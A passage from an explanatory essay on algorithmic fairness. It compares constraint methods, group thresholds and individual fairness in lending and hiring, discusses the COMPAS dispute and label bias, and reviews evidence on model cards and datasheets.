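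Each round is an ordinary training problem in which some mistakes carry a larger penalty than others, which is why Agarwal and colleagues call their method a reduction. Engineers can therefore keep the learning algorithm they already use, as long as it can take such penalties into account. The method requires data on people's groups during training, but the finished model can work without an applicant's group. A model without that information can respond to the penalties only through features that correlate with the group, such as postcode.

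The method produces a mixture of the models from all the rounds, and the bank must pick one at random for each applicant. Two people with identical files may therefore get different decisions. If there are only two groups, engineers can avoid this by trying many combinations of penalties and keeping the single model they like best. With more groups, this takes too long, because even four groups under equalised odds would require a search in six dimensions.

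Agarwal and colleagues proved that the mixture has nearly the lowest error possible under the condition, and that it nearly satisfies the condition for new applicants from the same population. The guarantee is weakest for small minorities, because the margin by which the mixture may miss the condition usually shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the group. The margin is about ten times wider for a group with 100 people in the training data than for one with 10,000. The guarantee also becomes worthless if engineers impose conditions that contradict each other. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method from yes-or-no decisions to several categories and from one fairness measure to several at once, and proves that the contest still converges.

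### After training: a threshold for each group

In the worked examples, reweighing and prices both gave the two groups different thresholds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which proposed equalised odds, explains how to set such thresholds directly, without retraining the model. For equal opportunity, the bank needs one threshold for each group, chosen so that the same share of repayers in both groups gets a loan.

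Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because the same thresholds must also produce equal approval rates among non-repayers. If the score predicts better in one group than in the other, there may be no pair of thresholds, one for each group, that meets both conditions. The bank can solve this by setting an upper and a lower threshold within a group. It approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves applicants in between at random, with a fixed probability.

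This can make some people worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose the bank's model approves 80% of repayers in group A but only 70% in group B, and 20% of non-repayers in both. The bank can equalise the rates without changing any decision in group B by randomly refusing 13% of the group A applicants the model approved and approving 3% of those the model refused. The number of repayers in group A who get a loan falls from 48 to 42, and nobody in group B benefits.

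Hardt, Price and Srebro defend equalised odds partly because of the incentive it creates. When a bank can't predict well for a group, the applicants in that group usually suffer, though they can do nothing about it. Under equalised odds the bank also loses money, so it has a reason to collect better data on that group. Hardt, Price and Srebro recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

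They estimated the cost of different rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They imagined a lender that makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender earns the most by setting a separate threshold for each group at the score where 82% do not default. Under the other rules, it earns the following shares of that maximum.

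| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using a single threshold for all groups costs the lender almost nothing, but Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others who would not have defaulted. Equalised odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender has to act as if its predictions for every group were as poor as those for the group it predicts worst.

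Another disadvantage of group thresholds is that the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, and the law may forbid it to use that information. Kamiran and Calders also object on principle, because they find it contradictory to use a protected attribute in a decision to ensure that the decision doesn't depend on it.

### Treating similar people similarly

All of these constraints compare group averages, and a model can satisfy them while treating individuals badly, as when a bank meets demographic parity by handing out one group's loans by lottery. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition that rules this out. Similar people must be treated similarly, whatever groups they belong to. In symbols, every pair of people x and y must satisfy

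D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) gives the probability of each decision about person x, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The distance d measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the decision, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different). If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so if the first has a 75% chance, the second must have a chance between 65% and 85%.

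In lending, individual fairness requires an applicant's chance of approval to rise gradually with their score. A threshold of 0.8 breaks this rule, because applicants who score 0.799 and 0.801 are almost identical, but one is certain to be refused and the other is certain to get a loan. The bank can still choose the most profitable set of probabilities that meets the condition, and Dwork and colleagues show that a computer can find it efficiently by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The condition must hold for every pair of applicants, and even 200 applicants form 19,900 pairs.

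Dwork and colleagues' approach needs a distance measure that defines how similar two people are, and they admit that justifying one is one of the most challenging parts. They imagine that a regulator would impose the measure or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. Experts could judge how similar pairs of people are, but their time is expensive. Credit scores already serve as a rough measure of similarity, but if the scores are biased, a fairness condition based on them will be biased too.

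The measure also affects outcomes for groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the two groups as a whole are close together under the measure. If the measure includes wealth, and redlining has left group B with less of it, group B can keep getting fewer loans. One remedy is to change the measure, for instance by treating the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest applicants from other groups. But people then have to agree on how much to change it, which raises much the same dispute as choosing a group measure.

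Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that individual fairness is still rarer than group fairness in real systems because suitable measures for it are hard to specify. Group measures need only data on decisions, group membership and, for some, outcomes.

### The case for stating values as constraints

In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth make a general case for constraints. A learning algorithm optimises only what its designers ask for, so designers who want fairness or privacy have to define it precisely enough for a computer to enforce. Kearns and Roth think this precision is useful in itself because it exposes hidden disagreements. Two managers who both want "fair" lending may not discover that they disagree until they have to choose a measure of fairness and decide how much unfairness to tolerate.

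Kearns and Roth want people, rather than the algorithm, to make the value judgments. Engineers would work out the lowest possible error at each level of unfairness, which gives a curve of options called a Pareto frontier. Others, such as managers or lawmakers, would then choose a point on the curve. The table of lenders' profits is a rough version of such a set of options. It shows that equal opportunity costs 7% of profits, but not whether it is worth that much.

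Some recent software automatically produces a menu of models with different combinations of accuracy and fairness. *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) uses an evolutionary search to find settings for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The search repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far. It also flips the protected attribute for some people in the training data, so that, for example, some men appear as women. It keeps the models with the best combinations of accuracy and equal selection rates, and the user picks one.

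Even precise conditions can miss groups they don't name. A company could satisfy separate conditions for race and sex and still hire no Black women, which was the problem in the General Motors lawsuit. Kearns and colleagues have worked on constraints that cover many combinations of such traits, building on an early version of the reductions method. But more combinations mean smaller subgroups, for which the guarantees are weaker.

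### How much accuracy do constraints cost?

Kamiran and Calders calculated how much accuracy a model that never makes mistakes would lose by satisfying demographic parity. For each percentage point cut from the gap in selection rates, accuracy falls by one point multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. For the bank, a flawless model would have a gap of 20 points, and each group is half the population, so closing the gap would reduce accuracy by 10 points. The bank would refuse ten people from group A who would have repaid and approve ten from group B who would not. Requiring equalised odds would not reduce accuracy, because a flawless model already satisfies it.

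Because real models make mistakes, narrowing the gap between groups reduces accuracy less than it would with a perfect model. A bank can start by changing its decisions about borderline applicants, where the model is little better than guessing. When Kamiran and Calders tried this on American census data, the first reductions in the gap lowered accuracy very little, and later ones lowered it more.

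Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with reweighing, relabelling and group thresholds on four datasets, which covered incomes, reoffending, American bar exams and prestigious jobs in the Netherlands. Nearly all the methods greatly reduced unfairness without losing much accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where errors increased the most. Reweighing often left large gaps between groups. The reductions method did at least as well as the others, and it sometimes made fewer errors than group thresholds at a similar level of fairness.

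In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that comparisons between thresholds and other methods have been unfair to thresholds. Researchers usually required thresholds to satisfy equalised odds exactly but let other methods fall slightly short, which is easier. They also built the methods on different underlying models, so a method could perform better just because it started from more accurate scores.

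To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt developed a procedure they call unprocessing. They keep the scores of a model trained under a constraint and choose the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They then take the model with the best scores and reset its thresholds, allowing the same amount of unfairness as the competing methods.

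They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, each covering between 49,000 and 2.3 million people. The main tests used American census data, with four racial groups, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. For each test they trained 20 types of model, including versions of the reductions method, with 50 settings each. In every case, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model did at least as well as any other method, within the margin of error, at every level of unfairness. The reductions method also took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

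Researchers had widely assumed that thresholds were inferior to more complicated methods. Cruz and Hardt think the result should not be surprising, because Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved in 2016 that thresholds are close to optimal when the underlying scores are. Constrained training was still useful in some tests. On three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method produced the model with the best scores, apparently because its scores happened to be more accurate. Cruz and Hardt also found that allowing a small gap, five percentage points in one example, can remove the need for coin tosses.

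Their study is the strongest evidence on this question because it compares methods at the same level of fairness and gives each many attempts. A bank that wants equalised odds and may use race in its decisions should probably begin by setting a separate threshold for each racial group. If it may not use race when deciding, it can't set those thresholds, and the reductions method becomes more attractive. The study covers only tabular data, so its conclusion may not hold for images or text.

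*Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021) tested whether making models fairer reduced their accuracy in projects on education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. In these projects, agencies could help only a limited number of people and used a model to choose them. Adjusting the choices after the model was trained made them much fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. This may be because the adjustment mostly swaps people near the cut-off, who have similar chances of needing help.

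The newest comparisons suggest that averages can hide the harm a constraint does. D'Alosio and Moussa tested FairRF against 26 alternatives on 11 combinations of data and protected attributes. It made ordinary models significantly fairer while keeping their predictions about as good, and it improved different fairness measures more consistently than existing methods did. But in simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, accuracy also stayed the same while a minority suffered more missed cases, so a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that a constraint is harmless.

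The loss from a fairness constraint depends on what people measure. In the credit score study, demographic parity reduced a lender's profits by 30%, whereas the public projects lost almost no accuracy. A bad loan costs a lender several times what a good one earns, so a few extra defaults can be expensive. The two studies also used different data and fairness conditions, so another organisation cannot use either figure to predict its own loss.

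### What benchmarks leave out

All of these tests measure accuracy against recorded labels. If the labels reflect prejudice, a fairer model will disagree with them more often and appear less accurate. For example, if the hiring model learned from raters who underrated women, a version that rated women correctly would be marked wrong for every woman the raters had underrated. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on accuracy is debatable in such cases, but they see no neutral alternative, because any other test would require guessing which labels are wrong.

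Researchers also usually split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the people in the test resemble those in the training data. But a bank's applicants change when interest rates rise or a factory closes, and thresholds that equalised error rates last year may not do so this year. A bank also doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas the census data recorded everyone's income. And because nobody gets or loses a loan in a benchmark, researchers can't use it to measure how a constraint affects people's savings, credit records or decisions to apply again.

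Developers may also find it hard to use these methods well. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 public software projects that used ready-made fairness tools. To reduce bias, developers most often used methods that act during training, especially fairness constraints. Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 posts from the tools' discussion pages and found that developers had trouble working out what fairness meant in their situation, asked others which method to choose, and often didn't know how to check the results. Many of the projects were for learning and practice, so professional teams may do better. Benchmarks, however, leave out the choices that developers find hard, because researchers have already chosen the groups, the label and the measure.

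## Can a formal constraint capture what fairness requires?

A benchmark can measure how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy, but not whether the constraint requires the right thing. Critics argue that it often doesn't, because meeting it rules out another reasonable condition or harms the people it should protect. Auditors use many of the same measures, so most of these objections also apply to audits, though some are less serious there.

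### The measures contradict each other

In the example of 200 loans, the bank's model satisfied equalised odds but not predictive parity, and a formula explains why. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. Statisticians call the share of approved applicants who would repay the positive predictive value (PPV). As a share of the whole group, approved repayers make up TPR·p and approved non-repayers make up FPR·(1 − p), so

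PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)).

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, this gives the earlier figures of 86% for group A, where p is 0.6, and 73% for group B, where p is 0.4. The reason is easier to see in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment are the group's original odds multiplied by TPR / FPR, which is 4 in both groups. Group A's odds rise from 1.5 to 6, and group B's rise from 0.67 to 2.67. If the error rates are equal, approved applicants in both groups can have the same odds only if the groups had the same odds before selection, or if the bank never approves anyone who would default.

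Suppose the bank decides that predictive parity matters more, so 86% of approved applicants in group B must repay, as in group A. If it still approves 80% of the repayers in group B, it can approve only 9% of the non-repayers there, compared with 20% in group A.

A dispute over the risk-scoring tool COMPAS made this conflict famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of defendants in Broward County and called the tool biased against Black people. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018) reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, which created COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were almost equally likely to reoffend.

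Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct. In data on 6,150 of these defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She proved that if base rates differ and a tool satisfies predictive parity, the groups must differ in false positive rates, false negative rates or both. With these base rates, a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Some critics had objected that ProPublica counted too many scores as high, but a large gap remained at a stricter cut-off.

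Chouldechova also used ProPublica's figures to calculate how such a gap could affect sentencing. If a high score added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.4 months longer than white defendants who would not have, even though a given score corresponds to a similar chance of reoffending for both races.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration, which means that of the people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% repay in each group. They also required repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and non-repayers likewise. All of this is possible only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. To see why, let x be the average score of repayers and y that of non-repayers. Calibration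 makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p.

If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

In practice, a bank can accept small differences. If the base rates were 60% and 58%, the model's equal error rates would give predictive values of 86% and 85%, and few people would complain. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can nearly meet all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Suppose the base rates are 60% and 40%, the scores are calibrated, and the bank tolerates a gap of five percentage points between the groups in the average score of repayers and in that of defaulters. Repayers would then need an average score of at least 0.90 in group A and 0.85 in group B, which requires very accurate predictions.

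A better defence of constraints is that measures of fairness conflict whether or not anyone writes a constraint. Courts that used COMPAS got similar predictive values and unequal error rates, even if no judge had considered the alternative. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so abandoning algorithms would not avoid the problem. To write a constraint, somebody has to decide which measure matters most, as officials in Amsterdam had to for a welfare model.

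The COMPAS dispute was about audits, since ProPublica and Northpointe had examined the same scores with different measures. But an auditor can publish both results and let readers weigh them, while a developer who builds a constraint into an algorithm has to give priority to one measure.

### Equal error rates can leave everyone worse off

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, were less troubled by these theorems because they thought the conflicting measures were flawed to begin with. They pointed out that a group's error rates depend on how risk is spread within the group, as well as on how an institution treats people.

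Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 60%, and its estimates are exactly right. In one group of 100 people, half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 10% chance. In another group of the same size, half have a 70% chance and half have a 30% chance. Both groups have a base rate of 50%, and the bank approves half of each. But it approves 5 of the 50 non-repayers in the first group and 15 of the 50 in the second, so the false positive rates are 10% and 30%, even though the bank holds everyone to the same standard. To make the rates equal, it would have to refuse some people with a 70% chance of repaying or approve some with a 10% chance.

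In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes for about 15,000 American adults from age, body mass index and race. If doctors tested everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans. To test 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a test, and some white Americans at low risk would have one they did not need.

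Corbett-Davies and Goel found a similar problem in Broward County. They supposed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining anyone with at least a 25% risk of committing one. Equal false positive rates would instead require detaining white defendants at a risk of 17% or more and Black defendants at 31% or more. If violent crime mostly happens within communities, Black communities would suffer more of it.

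Hardt, Price and Srebro defended equalised odds partly because it rewards an institution for collecting better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel replied that a high false positive rate often has nothing to do with poor data. In Broward County, risk estimates ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. A designer could even equalise the false positive rates by making the predictions for Black defendants worse. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's simulation, the rates became equal when those predictions were barely better than random. Equalised odds would rule this out because it also requires equal true positive rates, but a condition on false positives alone would not.

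The police could also lower the false positive rate by arresting more harmless people. If 420 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend have high scores, the rate is 42%. Arresting another 909 Black people who get low scores and don't reoffend would reduce it to 22%, without helping any of the 420.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if that helps, and apply one threshold to everyone. This works well for diabetes screening, where patients and doctors want the same thing and nobody has to compete for a test. It works less well if the estimates are biased or if mistakes harm some people more than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different standards may sometimes be right, for example if lending more to a poorer group improves the distribution of wealth in the long run.

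For allocating limited university places, Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend stating the goals, such as diversity and academic preparation, and choosing students to achieve them. They show that popular fairness conditions can produce a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen this way. But a university that uses a computer to choose students must still express its goals in a formula, so their argument counts against particular conditions, not against formalising fairness in general.

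The objection weakens audits at least as much. An auditor who finds false positive rates of 10% for one group and 30% for another cannot tell from these figures whether the bank discriminated. Calibration is no more reliable as a test. A bank could score people only by postcode and ignore their income and payment history, which would shut out reliable borrowers in poor areas. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores would still be calibrated. An auditor with access to the files can look for ignored information and check whether both groups face the same threshold, whereas an algorithm that has to equalise error rates will change the decisions whatever caused the gap.

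### A loan can harm the borrower

Even when a constraint gets more people approved, approval may not help them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens after the bank decides. A borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. If someone with score x repays with probability ρ(x), the expected change is

Δ(x) = c₊·ρ(x) + c₋·(1 − ρ(x)),

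where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting. The change in a group's average score is the sum of these changes for everyone approved, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose repaying adds 50 points and defaulting takes away 100, so borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank breaks even when that chance is 80%. Of the 100 people in group B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, 20 have a 25% chance and 40 have a 5% chance, which makes the base rate 40%. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

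| Loans in group B | Change in the group's average score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +7.0 | The bank's most profitable choice |
| 40 | +9.5 | The group gains more |
| 50 | +3.3 | The group gains less |
| 56 | −0.5 | The group would be better off with no loans |

If the bank approves 56% of group A, demographic parity requires it to approve 56% of group B, as in the last row. A constraint requiring 40 loans would have done more good than the bank's own choice.

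Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some settings, demographic parity lowers the average and equal opportunity does not. Under a mild assumption, a bank that maximises profit without a fairness constraint never lowers the average. In the lending example, this is because the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a better score. Results on American credit scores from 2003 were consistent with the theory.

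The model covers one round of lending, in which a refusal does not change anyone's score. In reality, someone refused a loan may miss a chance to train for a better job, and if refusals do harm, the case for extra loans is stronger. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness conditions are less likely to do damage when the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, which is the kind of mistake many supporters of constraints have in mind.

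Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked when a fairer policy would also be better for the bank. They started with policies that offered the best available combinations of fairness and low costs on past data, then evaluated each policy on the population it would create. They proved that a bank that gives fairness little weight can increase fairness and lower its costs by giving fairness more weight. This happens if a loan to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the bank less than if it had refused them.

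That result applies to policies that try to help the worst-off group and never reduce any group's approvals. A policy that aims at equality may also refuse more people from the advantaged group, so the bank's gains on one group must outweigh its losses on the other. In tests on credit data, policies that gave fairness little weight did worse than fairer ones when the bank's costs came only from people it had approved. But Valdrighi and colleagues found that a bank that counts only its errors can appear to do better because its applicants have become less creditworthy. They cite a result by Somerstep and colleagues that common fairness measures may no longer conflict once decisions change the population.

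Whether a constraint helps people therefore depends on what loans and refusals do to them, which approval rates and error rates do not measure. A one-time audit does not measure these effects either. If the bank repeats its tests every six months, as in the sample record, its auditors can also look up what happened to earlier borrowers.

### Fair to every group, unfair to their combinations

Suppose a bank has 200 loan applicants, 50 men and 50 women from each of two groups, A and B. The bank approves every man in group A, every woman in group B and nobody else. It has approved half of each group and half of each sex, so demographic parity holds for both attributes, but it has rejected every woman in group A and every man in group B. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

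Their remedy extends the contest between a learner and an opponent. The opponent searches a large collection of subgroups for the one with the worst violation, taking subgroup size into account, and the learner adjusts the model. A related method, multicalibration, aims for scores that mean the same thing in every subgroup the search can identify. The developer looks for a subgroup whose scores are too high or too low on average, corrects them, and repeats until the search finds no more. Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, because the corrections bring scores closer to the true rates, but it does not equalise error rates.

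Both methods need a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. To estimate each combination's approval rate to within about five percentage points, a developer needs roughly 385 people from each, or 394,000 in total, even if the population divides evenly among them. Searching so many subgroups can also take too long, so developers use approximate searches that may miss some.

Auditors have the same shortage of data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often report chance differences in small subgroups as violations and miss real differences in large groups. If an employer hires 5 of 10 people from one subgroup and 3 of 10 from another, the impact ratio is 0.6, which violates the four-fifths rule but could easily be chance. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,100 of 10,000, the ratio is 0.82, which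 passes, although chance could hardly explain the gap. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to a subgroup's size and identify where there are too few people to reach a conclusion. An auditor can report that the data are inconclusive, but a lender's algorithm still has to approve or reject the applications.

Ferrara also warns that opposite biases can cancel out. A model may favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the overall rates match. To detect this, Ferrara trains a second model to predict each person's group from how much each feature contributed to the first model's decision about them. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently.

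### When the labels hide discrimination

Equalised odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity treat the recorded labels as the truth. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026), a study of age discrimination, measured how misleading this can be. It used data from an earlier experiment in which economists sent more than 40,000 invented CVs to American employers. The applicants had comparable skills and experience, but employers called back 19% of those aged about 30 and only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

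Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network to imitate the employers. To make the models fairer, they deleted some older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then picked the top 16% of applicants in a test set, and the researchers compared false positive rates for younger and older applicants. The random forest seemed to favour older applicants slightly, by about 3 percentage points, when judged by the employers' real decisions.

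The researchers then estimated what employers would have done without age discrimination. They predicted each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older person, then changed the labels that age seemed to have affected most until the two groups had equal callback rates. Measured against the corrected labels, the same random forest favoured younger applicants by about 4 points, and the neural network by nearly 10. The original labels had hidden this because, if a model picked a good older applicant whom employers had unfairly ignored, her selection counted as a mistake.

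When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the random forest's gap on corrected labels grew to 13 points, but on the original labels it still appeared to favour older people. Training the random forest on corrected labels, as well as testing it on them, reduced its original gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same technique produced the labels for both training and testing.

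The 10-point figure is not a general estimate of how far off fairness measures are. Sariola and colleagues had no record of who deserved a callback, and their models predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance. They also tested a simple way of adjusting the data, which doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model. But a stricter method that equalised error rates on the original labels would have had the same misleading target.

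Supporters of constraints can reply that the right condition sometimes corrects for biased labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proved that equal opportunity can do so under certain assumptions, whereas equalised odds and demographic parity cannot. Suppose 50 of 100 women are suitable for a job, but prejudiced raters marked 20 of these 50 as unsuitable. A perfect model would select all 50. Measured against these ratings, its true positive rate would be 100% for women, the same as for correctly rated men, but its false positive rate would be 29% for women (20 of the 70 rated unsuitable) and zero for men. The model would therefore satisfy equal opportunity but violate equalised odds.

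This works only if the raters never marked unsuitable women as suitable and if their prejudice affected suitable women more or less at random. Other research also depends on assumptions about how the labels went wrong. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that the labeller was biased but otherwise tried to be accurate. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes how to check whether a given dataset could have come from biased labelling of a population with equal rates, and concludes that this is unlikely for one example. Even a model trained on unbiased labels can treat nearly identical applicants differently because of a protected attribute, according to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026).

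An audit that calculated error rates from the employers' decisions would have missed the discrimination too. Auditors can get better evidence by sending out matched CVs or, in medicine, by comparing a label such as the cost of care with direct measures of illness. Engineers could use the same evidence to choose a better label or constraint.

### What surrounds the model

A constraint applies to a model, but an institution decides what happens to people. Selbst and colleagues argued that engineers leave out this institution when they treat fairness as a property of software. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, describes the formalism trap as reducing a complex social idea to a simple metric that a computer can optimise.

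A hiring system at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, shows how much a constraint on a model can miss. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited seven stages of the process, which included automated processing, staff judgement and employers' decisions. It found no candidates aged 55 or over, although they make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. A constraint on the matching software could not have helped people in this age group, because none of them were in the data. The agency would also have struggled to impose or check such a constraint, because it uses another company's platform and lacks key information about how the platform matches candidates to jobs.

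Small differences can also build up from one stage to the next. If three stages in a row each have an impact ratio of 0.9, each satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio of 0.73 does not. An organisation could set its target for the final result instead, but employers and staff make some of the decisions, and no algorithm can force them to meet that target.

A system can even meet a fairness condition because it fails at its task. Webster tested eight AI platforms on CVs and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. If a tool gives everyone nearly the same score, groups will have similar scores too.

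Constraints can still be useful for the part of the process they cover. Webster cites a study by Kassir and colleagues of hiring models that a commercial platform built for 26 employers and trained partly for fairness. Across about 400,000 candidates, the average impact ratio was 0.93 between Black and white candidates and 0.98 between women and men. The researchers have ties to the platform, and the figures describe how the models assessed candidates, not whom the employers eventually hired.

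Audits can be just as narrow. Webster cites a warning from Sloane and colleagues that auditors may approve flawed systems if they concentrate on demographic parity and do not question a tool's assumptions or reliability. In Barcelona, the auditors noticed that older people were missing because they followed the whole process and compared its candidates with the city's labour force. They would not have noticed this by comparing the software's results only for the candidates in the system.

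## Does recording bias lead anyone to reduce it?

Barcelona's auditors noticed that older candidates were missing, but someone still had to act on that finding. The case for documentation assumes that once people can see a bias, somebody will reduce it. For that to happen, developers have to write the records, their colleagues have to read them and spot the problem, and the company has to want to fix it and know how.

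### Are the records filled in?

Much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied the nearly 75,000 models on the site in October 2022. About 43% had a model card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used a keyword-search program to see which sections of the 32,111 cards developers had filled in.

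| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the completed sections seldom covered bias. Only 30% of the limitations sections, or about 5% of all cards, discussed problems with the data, such as bias or poor coverage. The evaluation sections mostly gave results for the whole test set, so they lacked the breakdown by group that was the main innovation of model cards. Among the most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that nobody should use the model for medical diagnosis. Users can't learn from such a disclaimer which groups the model works poorly for. But many models on the site have nothing to do with decisions about people, so a missing breakdown often does no harm.

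Automation can get a section of a model card filled in. About 85% of the environmental sections came from software that builds models and automatically writes part of the card. But people don't have to think about a section that is filled in for them, which is why Gebru and colleagues had opposed automating datasheets.

One of the researchers wrote proper model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took only about 40 minutes. Downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. Developers who want users therefore have a reason to write cards, but not to include bad results in them.

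A newer count, in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), covers only 100 cards from the same site. More than 90% included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% described uses the model was unsuitable for, and about 20% covered how people could interpret its workings. The two counts used different categories and samples, so the higher figure for evaluation doesn't prove that documentation has improved. In both, developers described technical details far more often than risks.

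### Do records change what engineers notice?

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested datasheets in an experiment with 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students. The participants received a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to use its security cameras to recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs of faces to consider as training data. About 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% white people.

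Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well, which disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white. Everyone had about 25 minutes to make a plan while thinking aloud. Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before Boyd asked them anything, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

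Ten of the 11 people given the datasheet read it, although Boyd had worried that nobody would. One engineer skipped through the answers on confidentiality, saying "don't care", but began to feel uncomfortable after reading that nobody had analysed how using the data might affect the people in it. The one person who ignored the datasheet named no ethical problem, even when asked directly.

The conditions favoured the datasheet, because it stated the imbalance openly. A datasheet written by someone who had not noticed the imbalance might have helped less. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about bias in policing. All 12 people without a datasheet eventually named a problem when Boyd interviewed them about their plans, so a colleague who asks the right question in a meeting might achieve as much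 as a long document.

The experiment ended at the planning stage, so it provides little evidence about repairs. All four participants who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet. But participants disagreed about what better data would look like. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted the photographs to match the criminal population. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, though one soon gave up the idea.

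### Do teams have the means and the motive?

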